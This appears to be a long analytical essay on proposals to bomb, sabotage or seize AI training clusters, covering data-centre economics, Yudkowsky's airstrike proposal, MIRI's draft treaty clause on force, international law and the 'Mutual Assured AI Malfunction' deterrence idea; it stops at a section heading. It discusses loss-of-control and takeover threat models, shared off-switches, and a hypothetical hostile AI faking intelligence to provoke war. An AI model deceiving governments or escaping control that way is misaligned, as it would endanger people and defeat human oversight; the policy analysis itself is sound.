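# Destroying or Seizing AI Training Infrastructure to Stop Dangerous AI Development

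## What an AI project consists of and what destroying its hardware is meant to achieve

Developers train the most capable AI systems, called "frontier models", on many thousands of specialised chips working together as one machine. Only a few companies can afford such a training cluster. Some researchers and policy analysts fear that a model trained on one could escape human control or give one state lasting dominance over the others. They have proposed that governments be prepared to disable or take over a cluster before its owner produces such a model.

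The idea reached a general readership in March 2023, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, wrote in TIME magazine that states should enforce a ban on large training runs, by air strike if necessary. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) applied the idea to the rivalry between great powers. Under the regime they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. Both proposals mainly target hardware, which is only one of the things an AI project needs.

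### The parts of a project

During training, the cluster processes an enormous amount of text and other data and adjusts billions of numbers, called model weights, until the model performs well. A training run takes weeks or months and produces a file of these weights. Running the finished model for users, called inference, requires the same sort of chips, often in the same buildings.

| Part | Physical? | Can anyone copy it? | Lost when a site is lost? |
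|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | Yes | No, each one has to come from a factory | Yes |
| Buildings and power supply | Yes | No | Yes, wholly or in part |
| Chip supply chain | Yes | Only by building new factories, over years | No, it lies elsewhere |
| Model weights and checkpoints | No, they are files | Yes, quickly | Only if no copy exists elsewhere |
| Code and methods | No | Yes | Hardly ever |
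| Staff | Yes, they are people | No, though they can teach others | Mostly not, since researchers work elsewhere |
| Money | No | No | Reserves survive, but income may fall |

Chips are the most expensive part of an AI data centre. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, modelled the finances of a mid-sized data centre in ten countries and found that computing equipment makes up the large majority of the capital cost in all ten. Owners replace this equipment every three to six years. A strike on a working site therefore destroys very expensive equipment, but the owner would have had to replace it within a few years anyway.

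The best public figures on scale come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps a database of large AI sites. It measures computing power in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. In late November 2026 the largest site was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, with 1.475 million H100-equivalents and 1,246 megawatts of capacity for its computing hardware alone. The fifth-largest by electrical power had 636 megawatts. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. All 99 sites in the database totaled 15.7 gigawatts, or 20.4 with cooling and other overheads, compared with a peak demand of 11 gigawatts in New York City.

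These are estimates, and they go out of date within weeks. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), dated 6 November, still had Colossus 2 in second place with 946 megawatts. About four in five of these estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the top few sites is unreliable. The growth is much clearer. The largest site held about 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024, and Epoch AI finds that the record has doubled every seven months since. The biggest site now under construction should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

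Chinese sites seem to be much smaller than American ones. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts one at 81,000 H100-equivalents, roughly an eighteenth of Colossus 2, at a capital cost of $6.4 billion. Epoch AI estimates that an American site with the computing power of about 700,000 H100s cost about $35 billion.

The leading companies each use hardware in more than one building. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, rent nearly all of the hardware they use from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had access to about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. The largest single site in the world then held about 470,000, so OpenAI's compute equaled that of nearly four such sites.

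One site can also serve several companies, and Colossus 2 has at least three users. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that a machine's location doesn't determine who is using it, since many customers work remotely. Destroying one site would remove a fraction of one developer's compute and some of its competitors' too. That fraction might still matter more than its size suggests, because large single sites make it easier to train the most capable models.

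The chip supply chain consists of the firms that design the chips and the factories that make the chips, their memory and their packaging. An attack on a data centre leaves this supply chain intact, which produces chips in large numbers. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, the chips that Google designs for AI, in the third quarter of 2026. Together they had as much computing power as 2 million H100s, which is more than Colossus 2 has. Most of them presumably had buyers long before they left the factory, so a developer that had just lost a site would have to outbid those buyers to replace its chips.

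A Chinese developer that depends on domestic chips would have more difficulty replacing them. Huawei's output depends on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside each AI chip, and Epoch AI puts Nvidia's usable supply at 73 times Huawei's in 2026 and 11 times in 2028. After the same strike, one owner might replace its chips with a few months' worth of purchases, while another might be unable to replace them for years.

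Unlike chips, model weights can be copied. They fit on ordinary storage drives, and a company that serves a model to the public from several sites has to keep the weights at each of them. Destroying one site therefore does not eliminate a finished model that also runs elsewhere. A model still in training is more vulnerable. Engineers regularly save copies of its weights, called checkpoints, so that they can restart the run after a failure. If they store the checkpoints only at the cluster, destroying it erases the whole run, but if they also store them elsewhere, they lose only the training done since the last checkpoint saved elsewhere.

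Code is as easy to copy as weights, and methods spread through documents, conversation and people who change jobs. Better methods can make up for lost hardware because they raise algorithmic efficiency, meaning that the same result takes less compute. Analysts multiply this gain by the physical compute to get "effective compute". A developer that loses half its chips can train the same model as fast as before if it finds a method that needs half the computation.

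Epoch AI's earlier work suggests that most of the compute OpenAI spent on research and development in 2024 went to experiments rather than to the final training runs of its models. Much of what a cluster produces is therefore knowledge about what works, which is already held elsewhere by the time anyone attacks the cluster.

The people who hold this knowledge seldom work at the data centre, so an attack on the hardware usually leaves them in place. Some of what they know is tacit skill, held by individuals and teams, that no manual fully conveys. A project that kept its code but lost its staff might therefore struggle.

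A developer's money also survives the destruction of its hardware, at least at first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's filing for a public share sale as showing $141 billion raised and $131 billion still on hand, enough to pay for three or four $35 billion sites. Anthropic has also committed to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on compute. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) lists Amazon, Google, SpaceXAI and Broadcom among its suppliers, so losing any one of them would not cut off its compute.

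Destroying hardware would threaten a developer's income more than its savings. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and the company earns its revenue by running models for customers on the same kind of chips it uses for training. OpenAI used roughly half of its compute for inference in 2025. A developer that lost a large site would have to choose between serving its customers and continuing its research, and its investors might well lose confidence. A government project would not have this problem.

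### Four kinds of measure

Destruction means making the hardware permanently useless. The debate is mostly about kinetic strikes, which are attacks with bombs, missiles or drones. Such a strike is public, so the attacker has to answer for it, and it destroys little besides chips and buildings.

Sabotage is deliberate damage or disruption short of open military attack, and it is usually covert. Hendrycks and colleagues rank the options by escalation, from espionage through covert sabotage and open cyberattack to kinetic attack, which they think is probably unnecessary. Sabotage can target software and weights as well as machines, so it can ruin a training run without damaging the building. A saboteur who stays hidden avoids a crisis but may never learn how much damage the operation did. An owner who discovers the damage can go back to a clean checkpoint.

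In a seizure, someone takes control of the chips or the facility without destroying them. A government can do this by law on its own territory, but abroad it needs the host state's help or an armed force that can hold the site. The chips remain usable, so the new holder could switch them off, put them to harmless work, or continue the training run that caused the alarm.

Supervised dismantling requires the owner's agreement, though the owner may give it under pressure. The owner gives up the hardware while inspectors watch, count it and compare what they find with the records. Inspectors can also ask about chips in storage, undelivered orders and unnoticed sites, all of which bombing would leave intact. Even inspectors cannot prove that nobody kept a copy of the model weights, because weights are files, not machines that can be counted.

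### Delay and permanent prevention

People who argue about whether an attack "would work" often mean different things by it. An attack delays a project if the project reaches its goal later than it otherwise would have. Write T₀ for the date on which it would have got there undisturbed and T₁ for the date on which it gets there after the attack. The delay is

D = T₁ − T₀

and this is not the same as the time it takes to rebuild. Suppose that a project is on course to reach its goal in January 2029 and loses its cluster in January 2028, with a year of work still to do. If a new cluster takes two years and the work then goes on as before, the project finishes in January 2031, and the delay is two years. If its researchers use the wait to find methods that halve the remaining work, it finishes in July 2030, a year and a half late. If it can rent equivalent chips after three months, it is three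 months late, however long the ruined site takes to rebuild. D can even fall below zero. A government that had treated the project as one priority among many might, after an attack, give it everything.

Ending a project means that T₁ never comes. Damaging a site is not enough, because the project's money, staff and methods outlast it. The owner must also decide to give up, chips must remain scarce, or the attacker must return whenever building resumes. Hendrycks and colleagues write only that a standoff under MAIM "postpones the emergence of superintelligence", meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and they do not expect the standoff to last for decades.

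The value of a delay depends on what people do with it. Two years might be long enough to negotiate a treaty or make real progress on controlling the systems, but the only result might be a more secretive project. Assessing a proposed attack therefore means asking separately whether it would delay the project, whether it would end it, and whether either result would justify the harm and risk involved.

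### The case in five premises

Stated in full, the argument for destroying a project's hardware needs all of the following to be true.

1. The project depends on facilities that others can find. Epoch AI finds sites through announcements, news reports, permits and satellite images, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives its coverage in September 2026 as an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. The other 56% is not necessarily hidden. The database concentrates on sites that opened in 2024 or later and will draw at least about 100 megawatts, and its makers say that smaller ones are harder to find.

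2. An attacker can disable those facilities. This means enough of them to stop the work, and for a developer who rents from several landlords that could be many sites in more than one country. An Iranian drone has already hit an Amazon data centre, as Phillips-Robins and colleagues mention, but hitting a building and stopping an AI project are far apart.

3. The owner cannot make good the loss in the time that matters. A new American site takes about two years from approval to running chips, on the same authors' estimate, but the owner may not need a new site. Epoch AI reckons that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (now SpaceXAI) together probably had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and that a great deal of AI compute lay outside the leading laboratories altogether. How much of it a developer could get hold of after an attack is another matter, since other customers are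 using it.

4. The owner does not respond by trying harder or in secret. This is a claim about politics, and no count of chips can settle it.

5. The harm averted exceeds the harm and risk of the attack. On one side stands the danger from the AI system, multiplied by the chance that the danger was real and that the attack prevents it. On the other stand the dead and injured, the loss to everyone else who used the site, and the chance of a wider war.

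If the goal is only delay, an attack can succeed even if the owner rebuilds, provided that rebuilding takes long enough. Ending the project requires much stronger versions of the third and fourth premises. In either case, strong support for one premise does not make up for weak support for another. Knowing exactly where a cluster is does little good if its owner can resume the run on rented chips within weeks. A reader who gave each premise an 80% chance of being true, and treated them as independent, would give the whole argument about one chance in three. The premises are not really independent, and conditions that make one more likely to hold can make another less likely. Attacking many sites at once is more likely to stop the work than attacking one, but it is also more likely to make the owner determined to continue and to start a war.

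## Force as the enforcement of an international ban

The proposal to bomb data centres began as the final provision of a proposed international ban on training powerful AI models. In March 2023 an open letter asked AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful models for six months. Yudkowsky replied in TIME that six months was far too short. He thought that making a superhuman AI safe could easily take thirty years, and that a first failure would kill everyone, leaving no chance to learn from it. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium with no exception for governments or armed forces.

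Under his plan, governments would shut down all large clusters of AI chips (GPUs) and stop all large training runs. They would cap the compute that anyone may use to train a system, lower the cap as algorithms improved, and track every GPU sold. If intelligence showed that a country outside the agreement was building a cluster, they should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wrote that diplomats should rank preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that allied nuclear states should accept some risk of one.

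His proposed ban covered countries that had not agreed to it, because he believed that a superintelligence built anywhere would kill people everywhere. If the ban covered only the countries that agreed to it, one government could defeat it by staying out.

VICE took the article to mean that Yudkowsky preferred nuclear war to advanced AI, and objected that he wanted people to fear a hypothetical extinction more than a war his own measures might cause. Yudkowsky replied on Twitter that he had not proposed using nuclear weapons and still supported the taboo on using them first. He meant a conventional strike, with the risk that the other side would retaliate with nuclear weapons. He thought an alliance should be ready to destroy the data centre even if its owner had nuclear weapons and threatened to use them. He wanted governments to announce this well in advance, because he blamed both world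 wars on states being unclear about what they would fight over.

He also conceded that most international agreements bind only the states that sign them, so an alliance that declared its intent to strike a non-signatory would be doing something extraordinary. As a precedent, he cited Israel's 1981 air raid on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor. Some readers accused him of calling for violence. He answered that every law and treaty ultimately rests on force, that an honest writer admits this, and that lawful force differs from unlawful force. He did not expect governments to adopt the plan.

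### Objections and replies

In their most serious objection, critics reversed the roles and supposed that China gave the United States six months to dismantle OpenAI and ban AI research, and threatened to bomb data centres in Silicon Valley if it refused. Washington would almost certainly refuse, because it would suspect a bluff and could expect another ultimatum if it gave in. American developers would probably speed up, take less care over safety and move their clusters out of reach. At the deadline China would have to back down or attack a nuclear power. The critics concluded that such a threat makes war more likely without reducing the danger from AI.

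Yudkowsky replies that the threat would not be a bluff. He argues that a coalition that truly believed a cluster might kill its own people would attack it whatever the owner threatened, and that everyone is safer if the owner knows this beforehand. This is a good reason for a coalition that intends to strike to say so, but a weaker reason to expect a nuclear-armed owner to believe the threat, since the owner can announce just as firmly that it will retaliate. The coalition would have one advantage over China in the example, because it would have closed its own clusters first and would be asking only for equal treatment. But this would not remove a government's doubts about the danger if those doubts were why it stayed out.

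A world frightened enough of AI to risk nuclear war could also cut off a holdout's supply of chips, impose sanctions and spend billions or even trillions on safety research. Defenders of the plan can accept this and reserve force for a state that nothing else stops. But if the other measures worked at all, fewer cases would call for force and each remaining case would pose less danger, which weakens the argument for risking nuclear war.

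A ban enforced by force would also be imposed on people who never agreed to it. If Uganda had not signed the treaty and built a cluster to search for a cure for a disease, foreign governments would order it to stop and bomb the cluster if it refused. Supporters of the ban can reply that the victims of a runaway AI would not have agreed to that risk either. But that reply is only as strong as the evidence of danger, which Uganda would have had no part in judging.

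Anyone who wants a war could also use the policy to start one by faking evidence of a training cluster. Critics imagined a hostile AI doing this to turn its opponents against each other, but a government could do it too. False intelligence about Iraqi weapons helped bring about the 2003 invasion. Inspections are the obvious safeguard, but a state outside the agreement has no duty to admit inspectors.

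People who disagree about the plan often disagree mainly about the odds. Let p be the chance that a particular cluster would lead to human extinction if left alone, and q the share of that risk that an attack would remove. Let r be the chance that the attack sets off a nuclear war, and f the share of humanity that the war would kill. Leaving aside smaller harms and future generations, the attack reduces expected deaths only if

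p × q > r × f

With purely illustrative values of 50% for q, 10% for r and 50% for f, the attack makes sense if p is above 10%. Yudkowsky's estimate would be far above that threshold, since he thinks doom is close to certain under present methods, but an estimate of 1% would be far below it. If the attack would only delay the project and so remove a tenth of the risk, the threshold rises to 50%. Many experts put the chance that AI causes extinction at around 10%, but that figure covers all future AI, while p refers to one cluster. Counting future generations would lower the threshold, since extinction would prevent all of them from existing and a nuclear war might not.

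### The draft treaties

Others soon began drafting the ban as a treaty. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contains a draft moratorium modeled partly on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, later produced drafts that include military force as a means of enforcement.

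In August 2025, one of its researchers described an early version of the proposal in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025). The paper listed responses to a violation in order of severity, starting with closer inspection, followed by sanctions, visa bans and asset freezes, and ending with the destruction of AI infrastructure. Scher acknowledged that small data centres would be hard to find, that nobody yet knew how to verify a ban on research, and that the United States and China might each hide some chips for a secret project. He also said that many people would consider the proposal crazy and that the political will for it was missing.

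Two full drafts followed. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares. Its drafters write that they are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law, and they offer the text as an illustration. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains a version built around the United States and China. The two drafts have nearly identical clauses on force but differ a good deal in the bodies that supervise its use.

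| | Draft accompanying the book | Draft of November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Council | 15 states, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council | At first only the United States and China |
| Ordering a short-notice inspection | A majority of the Council | Consensus of the Council |
| Deciding to attack a facility | Any one party | Any one party |
| Ruling against an attack afterwards | A majority of the Council | Apparently consensus of the Council |

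Both drafts would let people do more with AI than the TIME article would. The November draft leaves existing models in use and allows small training runs. It forbids runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be kept in a monitored facility. The book's draft rates an H100 at 990 trillion operations per second. At that speed, 16 of them running nonstop would need two years to reach 10²⁴ operations.

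These numbers would not stay adequate for long. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, the limit of 16 chips would have to drop below one chip within three years, and the ban would reach ordinary consumer computers, which no air force could police. Force can therefore support the ban only while dangerous training needs large hardware, so the draft also restricts research into better algorithms.

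### Article XII, step by step

Article XII permits the use of force, under the name "Protective Actions". Any single party may decide to attack. The Executive Council may recommend an attack after finding a violation, but no state needs its permission. Under the November draft, inspecting a suspected site takes more agreement than bombing it, because an inspection requires the consent of both Washington and Beijing, while an attack requires only one government that considers its evidence good enough.

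The standard of proof is "credible evidence" that a state or other actor is carrying out, or imminently intends to carry out, activities aimed at superintelligence in breach of the agreement's rules. This standard applies to non-parties as well as parties. Article XII does not define credible evidence or require the acting state to show it to anyone before acting. The book's draft makes the accuser's task easier by counting any unauthorised AI development that breaks the training limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever its owner intends.

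Under the article, lesser measures come before force: trade restrictions or economic sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans, and an appeal to the UN Security Council. A party may skip them in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations", and it decides for itself when that exception applies. Because AI develops so quickly, nearly every serious case could look time-sensitive.

If these measures fail or there is no time for them, a party may sabotage AI development through cyber operations, intercept or seize chips, attack AI hardware, or physically disable supporting facilities. The action must be necessary and proportionate. The attacker must limit harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", and it may not use the action to change a regime, take resources or annex territory. At the start, or as soon as security permits, it must publish a statement giving its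 purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. The action ends when the coalition certifies that the danger has passed, when the owner surrenders or destroys the chips, or when the attacker decides that the threat is over.

The other parties promise not to treat such an attack as aggression and not to retaliate. The Council reviews the attack afterwards and can respond to an improper one with sanctions, extra monitoring or an order to give up AI hardware. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the Council acts by unanimous consensus. A ruling against an attack by the United States would therefore seem to need an American vote. The 15-member council in the book's draft would not have that problem.

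Abecassis, one of Scher's co-authors, describes the arrangement as a defensive military coalition of former rivals. Scher and colleagues say they spelled all this out, though similar agreements leave it unsaid, because deterrence works better if everyone knows what will provoke an attack, and because written conditions make the power harder to abuse. The first argument is Yudkowsky's, and it is sound as far as the trigger is concerned. But a government reading Article XII would still not know how much evidence the other side needs before attacking, or who would restrain an ally that acted on poor intelligence.

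The drafters cite as precedents the sanctions on Iran, the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iranian centrifuges, the Israeli and American air strikes of June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. These show that states have used force against dangerous programmes, but not that the force was lawful. Several are among the most disputed uses of force in recent decades.

### When a state may use force

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against the territorial integrity or political independence of another state. The two undisputed exceptions are self-defence, a right that Article 51 preserves "if an armed attack occurs", and force that the Security Council authorises to maintain or restore international peace and security.

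Article XII relies on self-defence. Its opening paragraph cites Article 51 and adds that the scale and speed of the threat may require "pre-emptive actions". Many governments and lawyers accept that a state may use force before it is attacked, but only if the attack is imminent. The usual starting point is the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837. The US Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, wrote that the necessity of self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". *A More Secure World* (2004), by a panel appointed by the UN Secretary-General, likewise says that a state may act alone against an imminent attack, but should take its evidence to the Security Council if it wants to act preventively against a more distant threat.

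A data centre under construction falls far short of this standard. Destroying it would be a preventive attack, although the drafters call it "pre-emptive". Even a training run in progress is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense, and the catastrophe MIRI fears most is an accident that no government intends.

The drafters' best legal argument is that imminence should depend on the last chance to act. If a superintelligence could not be stopped once it existed, the last opportunity for self-defence would come before it did anything hostile. This argument has some merit for a training run that is close to completion and that experts widely agree is dangerous, but much less for a data centre still under construction, when months of diplomacy remain possible. Any government that feared a neighbour's research could also make the same argument, and Article 2(4)'s prohibition on force would not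 survive many such claims.

A state could instead plead necessity, which does not require an armed attack. The UN's International Law Commission accepts that plea against a "grave and imminent peril", but not as an excuse for breaching the most fundamental norms, and it counts the ban on aggression as one of them.

A treaty would not remove the difficulty either, because it cannot impose duties on a state that has not consented to it, and under Article 103 of the UN Charter, UN members' Charter obligations prevail over those under any other agreement. The promise not to regard an attack as aggression therefore binds only the coalition's members. It could matter more among those members, since a state can consent to foreign military action on its territory. Lawyers disagree on whether consent given in a treaty years earlier still counts if the government objects when the attack takes place.

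The Security Council offers a much firmer legal basis for force than self-defence does. It can declare a situation a threat to the peace without waiting for an armed attack, and its decisions bind all UN members whether or not they have signed an AI agreement. It could order inspections, impose sanctions and, if those failed, authorise force. Each of these decisions needs nine of fifteen votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. Article XII mentions an appeal to the Council only as one of the lesser measures that normally precede an attack. If the Council declined to act, a party could still attack under the agreement, but it would have to justify the attack as self-defence.

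The UN Security Council has already judged a case much like the one Yudkowsky cited. On 7 June 1981, Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor and claimed self-defence, saying that Iraq would use it to make nuclear weapons. Twelve days later the Council, including the United States, unanimously adopted Resolution 487. It strongly condemned the raid as a "clear violation" of the UN Charter and called on Israel not to carry out any such act again. It also recognised Iraq's right to develop nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, considered Iraq entitled to redress, and called the raid a serious threat to the international system of nuclear inspections.

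That last point was important because Iraq belonged to the NPT and had accepted inspections, while Israel had stayed outside the treaty. Defenders of Article XII can fairly say that they would target only sites that no inspector had been able to check. The rest of the resolution is harder for them to answer. The Council knew that Israel feared a future weapon, and it gave no sign that this fear could justify the attack, though it imposed no sanctions. Whatever the raid did to Iraq's nuclear programme, Osirak supports Yudkowsky as evidence that a determined state may strike and accept the diplomatic consequences, but it counts against him as a legal precedent.

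### When a data centre is a lawful target

The law of armed conflict governs how states fight and limits what they may attack, even when they have good grounds for going to war. It applies equally to the aggressor and the victim. It would apply to a single air strike on a data centre, because the strike would begin an armed conflict between the two states.

In March 2026 Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in the Gulf, giving lawyers a real case to analyse. UNIDIR's *Clouds of war* (2026) calls the attack the first documented deliberate targeting of commercial data centres in a military operation. Moffet and Travers's *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) says it is believed to be the first direct military attack on one of the large American cloud companies. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* examines in detail what the law allowed Iran to hit, but not whether Iran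 had any right to use force.

An object may lawfully be attacked only if it is a military objective, which means it must meet two conditions. By its nature, location, purpose or use it must make an effective contribution to military action, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances of the time. Anything else is a civilian object. *Military objectives*, from NATO's cyber defence centre (CCDCOE), reports that the Red Cross treats this definition as customary law. The Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026) points out that "dual-use" is not a legal category, so a building that serves both soldiers and civilians must still be classed as either a military objective or a civilian object.

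A data centre that runs military AI or stores intelligence for current operations would usually meet both conditions. The particular site has to be serving the military, so a contract between its owner and an army is not enough. According to Just Security, a site where engineers once trained a military model does not qualify if it has no current or planned military use. In case of doubt, the attacker must presume that the site is civilian. Iranian state television said that one aim of the strikes was to find out what role the data centres played. The lawyers say this reverses the required order, because an attacker must know a site's role before striking it.

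Supporters of a ban worry most about a civilian laboratory losing control of its own model. On the ordinary reading of these rules, that laboratory's training cluster is a civilian object and may not be attacked, even if it is extremely dangerous, because it contributes nothing to anyone's military action. A less dangerous cluster that helps an army choose targets is a military objective. An object's "purpose" also counts, and this covers intended future use, so an attacker might argue that the owner's state is certain to use the finished model in war. The attacker would need evidence of the state's military plans, not just evidence that the model was powerful.

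One legal expert told The Intercept (2026) that, under the dominant view, a facility's contribution to military action can make the entire facility a military objective. Lawyers disagree about whether damage to the civilian servers inside must still be counted as civilian harm. The United States and Israel hold that it does not count separately if the attacker cannot hit one part of the building without damaging the rest. The Red Cross holds that it does, and that an attacker must refrain if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military gain. Under both views, the attacker must consider people in and around the building, as well as indirect injuries or damage, such as those caused when a hospital loses its computer systems.

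Under the Red Cross view, an attacker must also choose a less harmful method if one is feasible and would achieve the same result, which could mean a cyber operation against particular servers. Corrupting a model's weights might not count as an "attack", since CCDCOE notes disagreement over operations that only manipulate data. Article XII calls for restraint "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", which is looser than the customary rule that attackers must take all feasible precautions and avoid excessive harm. A general who took that phrase as permission to do less than the customary rule requires could comply with the agreement and still commit a war crime.

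Opinion on these questions is still changing. *Bombing Clouds* (Buzatu, 2026) concludes that commercial data centres supporting military AI may qualify as military objectives in some circumstances. SMEX, a digital-rights group, holds that data centres should not be lawful targets. Neither view would permit bombing a purely civilian cluster on the grounds that its model might be dangerous. A coalition that wanted to do this lawfully would need to change the law of armed conflict as well as the rules on going to war.

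### A non-signatory with a civilian cluster

Suppose a middle-sized country declines to join the ban and builds a cluster with the computing power of 100,000 H100s. It says the chips will run existing models for hospitals, schools and weather forecasts, and nobody has evidence that it is lying.

Under the TIME article, the cluster alone is reason enough to attack. The drafts are less clear. They bar non-parties from owning such hardware without supervision, but Article XII requires evidence of activities "aimed at" superintelligence, and running an existing model for hospitals would hardly qualify. However, the use could change quickly. At the 50% utilisation that Scher and colleagues assume in their cost estimates, the cluster would pass the limit of 10²⁴ operations in under six hours. That limit is deliberately cautious, and crossing it would not immediately produce a superintelligence.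 Still, a coalition that waited for proof of a forbidden run would get it only after the fact, so in practice it would have to decide based on what the cluster could do.

Using force here would clearly be unlawful. There is no actual or imminent armed attack and no military use, and Security Council Resolution 487, which condemned Israel's 1981 strike on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, is a close precedent. Refusing inspection would justify more suspicion, but it would not be credible evidence, because a government may have many reasons to keep foreigners out of its data centres.

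The coalition has better tools than force, and it can use them much earlier. It would control most of the supply of advanced chips, so a non-signatory could hardly collect 100,000 of them without an exporter's mistake or extensive smuggling. It could also offer inspection without membership. According to the notes to the book's draft, Taiwan is not a party to the NPT but admits nuclear inspectors through an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. A country that accepted such terms for its cluster would remove the reason for an attack. If it refused, the coalition could go to the Security Council, where the country would need a permanent member's veto to escape sanctions. Bombing an openly declared civilian site before trying these measures would breach the agreement's last-resort rule, unless the coalition called the case an emergency.

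### A violator with nuclear weapons or a veto

The violator could be one of the five permanent members of the Security Council, all of which have nuclear weapons. Two of them, the United States and China, lead the world in AI and are the founding members under the November draft. The state most able to break the ban is therefore likely to be one of those responsible for enforcing it.

If China secretly began a banned training run, it could refuse an inspection and veto any UN Security Council resolution. Under the majority voting in the book's draft treaty, the other members could order an inspection and record a violation, but nobody could compel China to admit the inspectors. Article XII would then leave each party free to attack by itself. The United States could justify an attack only by claiming self-defence, which most lawyers would reject, and it would be attacking a state able to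 destroy its cities. China would face the same obstacles if the United States broke the ban.

Yudkowsky discussed this case with Russia as the holdout. He argued that if Britain, America and China believed a large Russian cluster might annihilate everyone, they would not see letting Russia proceed as in their interest, even if Russia was certain to answer a strike with nuclear weapons. He said they should make this clear well in advance, even if they were wrong about the danger, because Russia needs to know what they will do. Two governments could therefore be honest, act reasonably on their own beliefs, and still fight a nuclear war over a cluster that was never dangerous, if neither gave way after making its commitments public.

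A violator that openly leaves the treaty raises the same problem. Under the book's draft, a party may withdraw with twelve months' notice, but it must first remove or disable its large clusters, and it can still be attacked afterwards. The drafters concede in their notes that such barriers are hard to enforce. North Korea left the NPT, built nuclear weapons, and has endured the sanctions. The drafters suggest stronger safeguards that a treaty could add in advance. The United States and China might install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's data centres, or make chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their licences. They might also keep important hardware in third countries, which could confiscate it if its owner left the treaty.

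Installing these devices would require a great deal of trust, and some do not exist yet. Against a nuclear-armed violator, they would still be more useful than Article XII, because the other side could stop the chips without sending aircraft into a nuclear power's territory. Without the devices, enforcement against the strongest states would depend on whether those states feared superintelligence more than they feared each other.

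## Sabotage as deterrence between rival powers

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is meant to restrain rival states without a treaty. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that great powers would honour a voluntary halt, because armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid and neither side could check what the other was doing. They expect that if one state came close to building an AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals would be frightened enough to sabotage the project. A government that foresaw this would have less reason to begin such a project.

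### Why a rival would attack

*Superintelligence Strategy* warns of an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without humans. Suppose one system could do first-rate research 100 times as fast as a person, and 10,000 copies of it worked without stopping. Even if they sped up progress only tenfold, they would fit a decade of AI development into a year. Their owner could then use them to develop military technology, such as a missile defence good enough to stop nuclear retaliation or a way to track nuclear submarines.

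Rivals have reason to fear that the owner of such an AI might be able to dictate terms to everyone else, or might lose control of it, which would endanger everyone, including the owner's own allies. A promise to use the AI peacefully addresses only the first fear, and rivals would have little reason to believe it.

The paper cites two Cold War cases to show that such fears can lead people to consider attacking first. Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the American government seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Neither attack happened, although the United States was then far stronger than China. The cases therefore show that governments will consider a preventive attack, but are poor evidence that they will carry one out.

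The highest step on the paper's escalation ladder, above kinetic strikes, is wider hostilities, in which the attacker threatens things unrelated to AI. Each step gives the other government a chance to stop before the next.

Hendrycks and colleagues think this standoff is already the default, but say governments must work to keep it stable. They recommend that governments discuss the escalation ladder openly, so nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. They also want governments to build large data centres far from cities and keep AI chips away from reckless regimes. Inspections would help governments tell a dangerous project from an ordinary consumer service. The inspector might be an AI that reports only whether a site is complying, so no foreign official sees the owner's secrets. Eventually the rivals might share an off-switch.

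The paper also argues that rival powers should leave their AI projects exposed to attack. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences, because a state that felt safe from retaliation might strike first. The paper proposes a similar understanding that nobody will fortify AI data centres. It estimates that building a data centre deep underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, which would give rivals years to react.

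This advice is awkward to follow, because the same paper tells governments to protect model weights from terrorists and other rogue actors. Security would have to be strong enough to keep out criminals but weak enough to let in a rival's intelligence service. No developer could be confident of getting this right, especially if criminals can buy or copy the tools that states use.

### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

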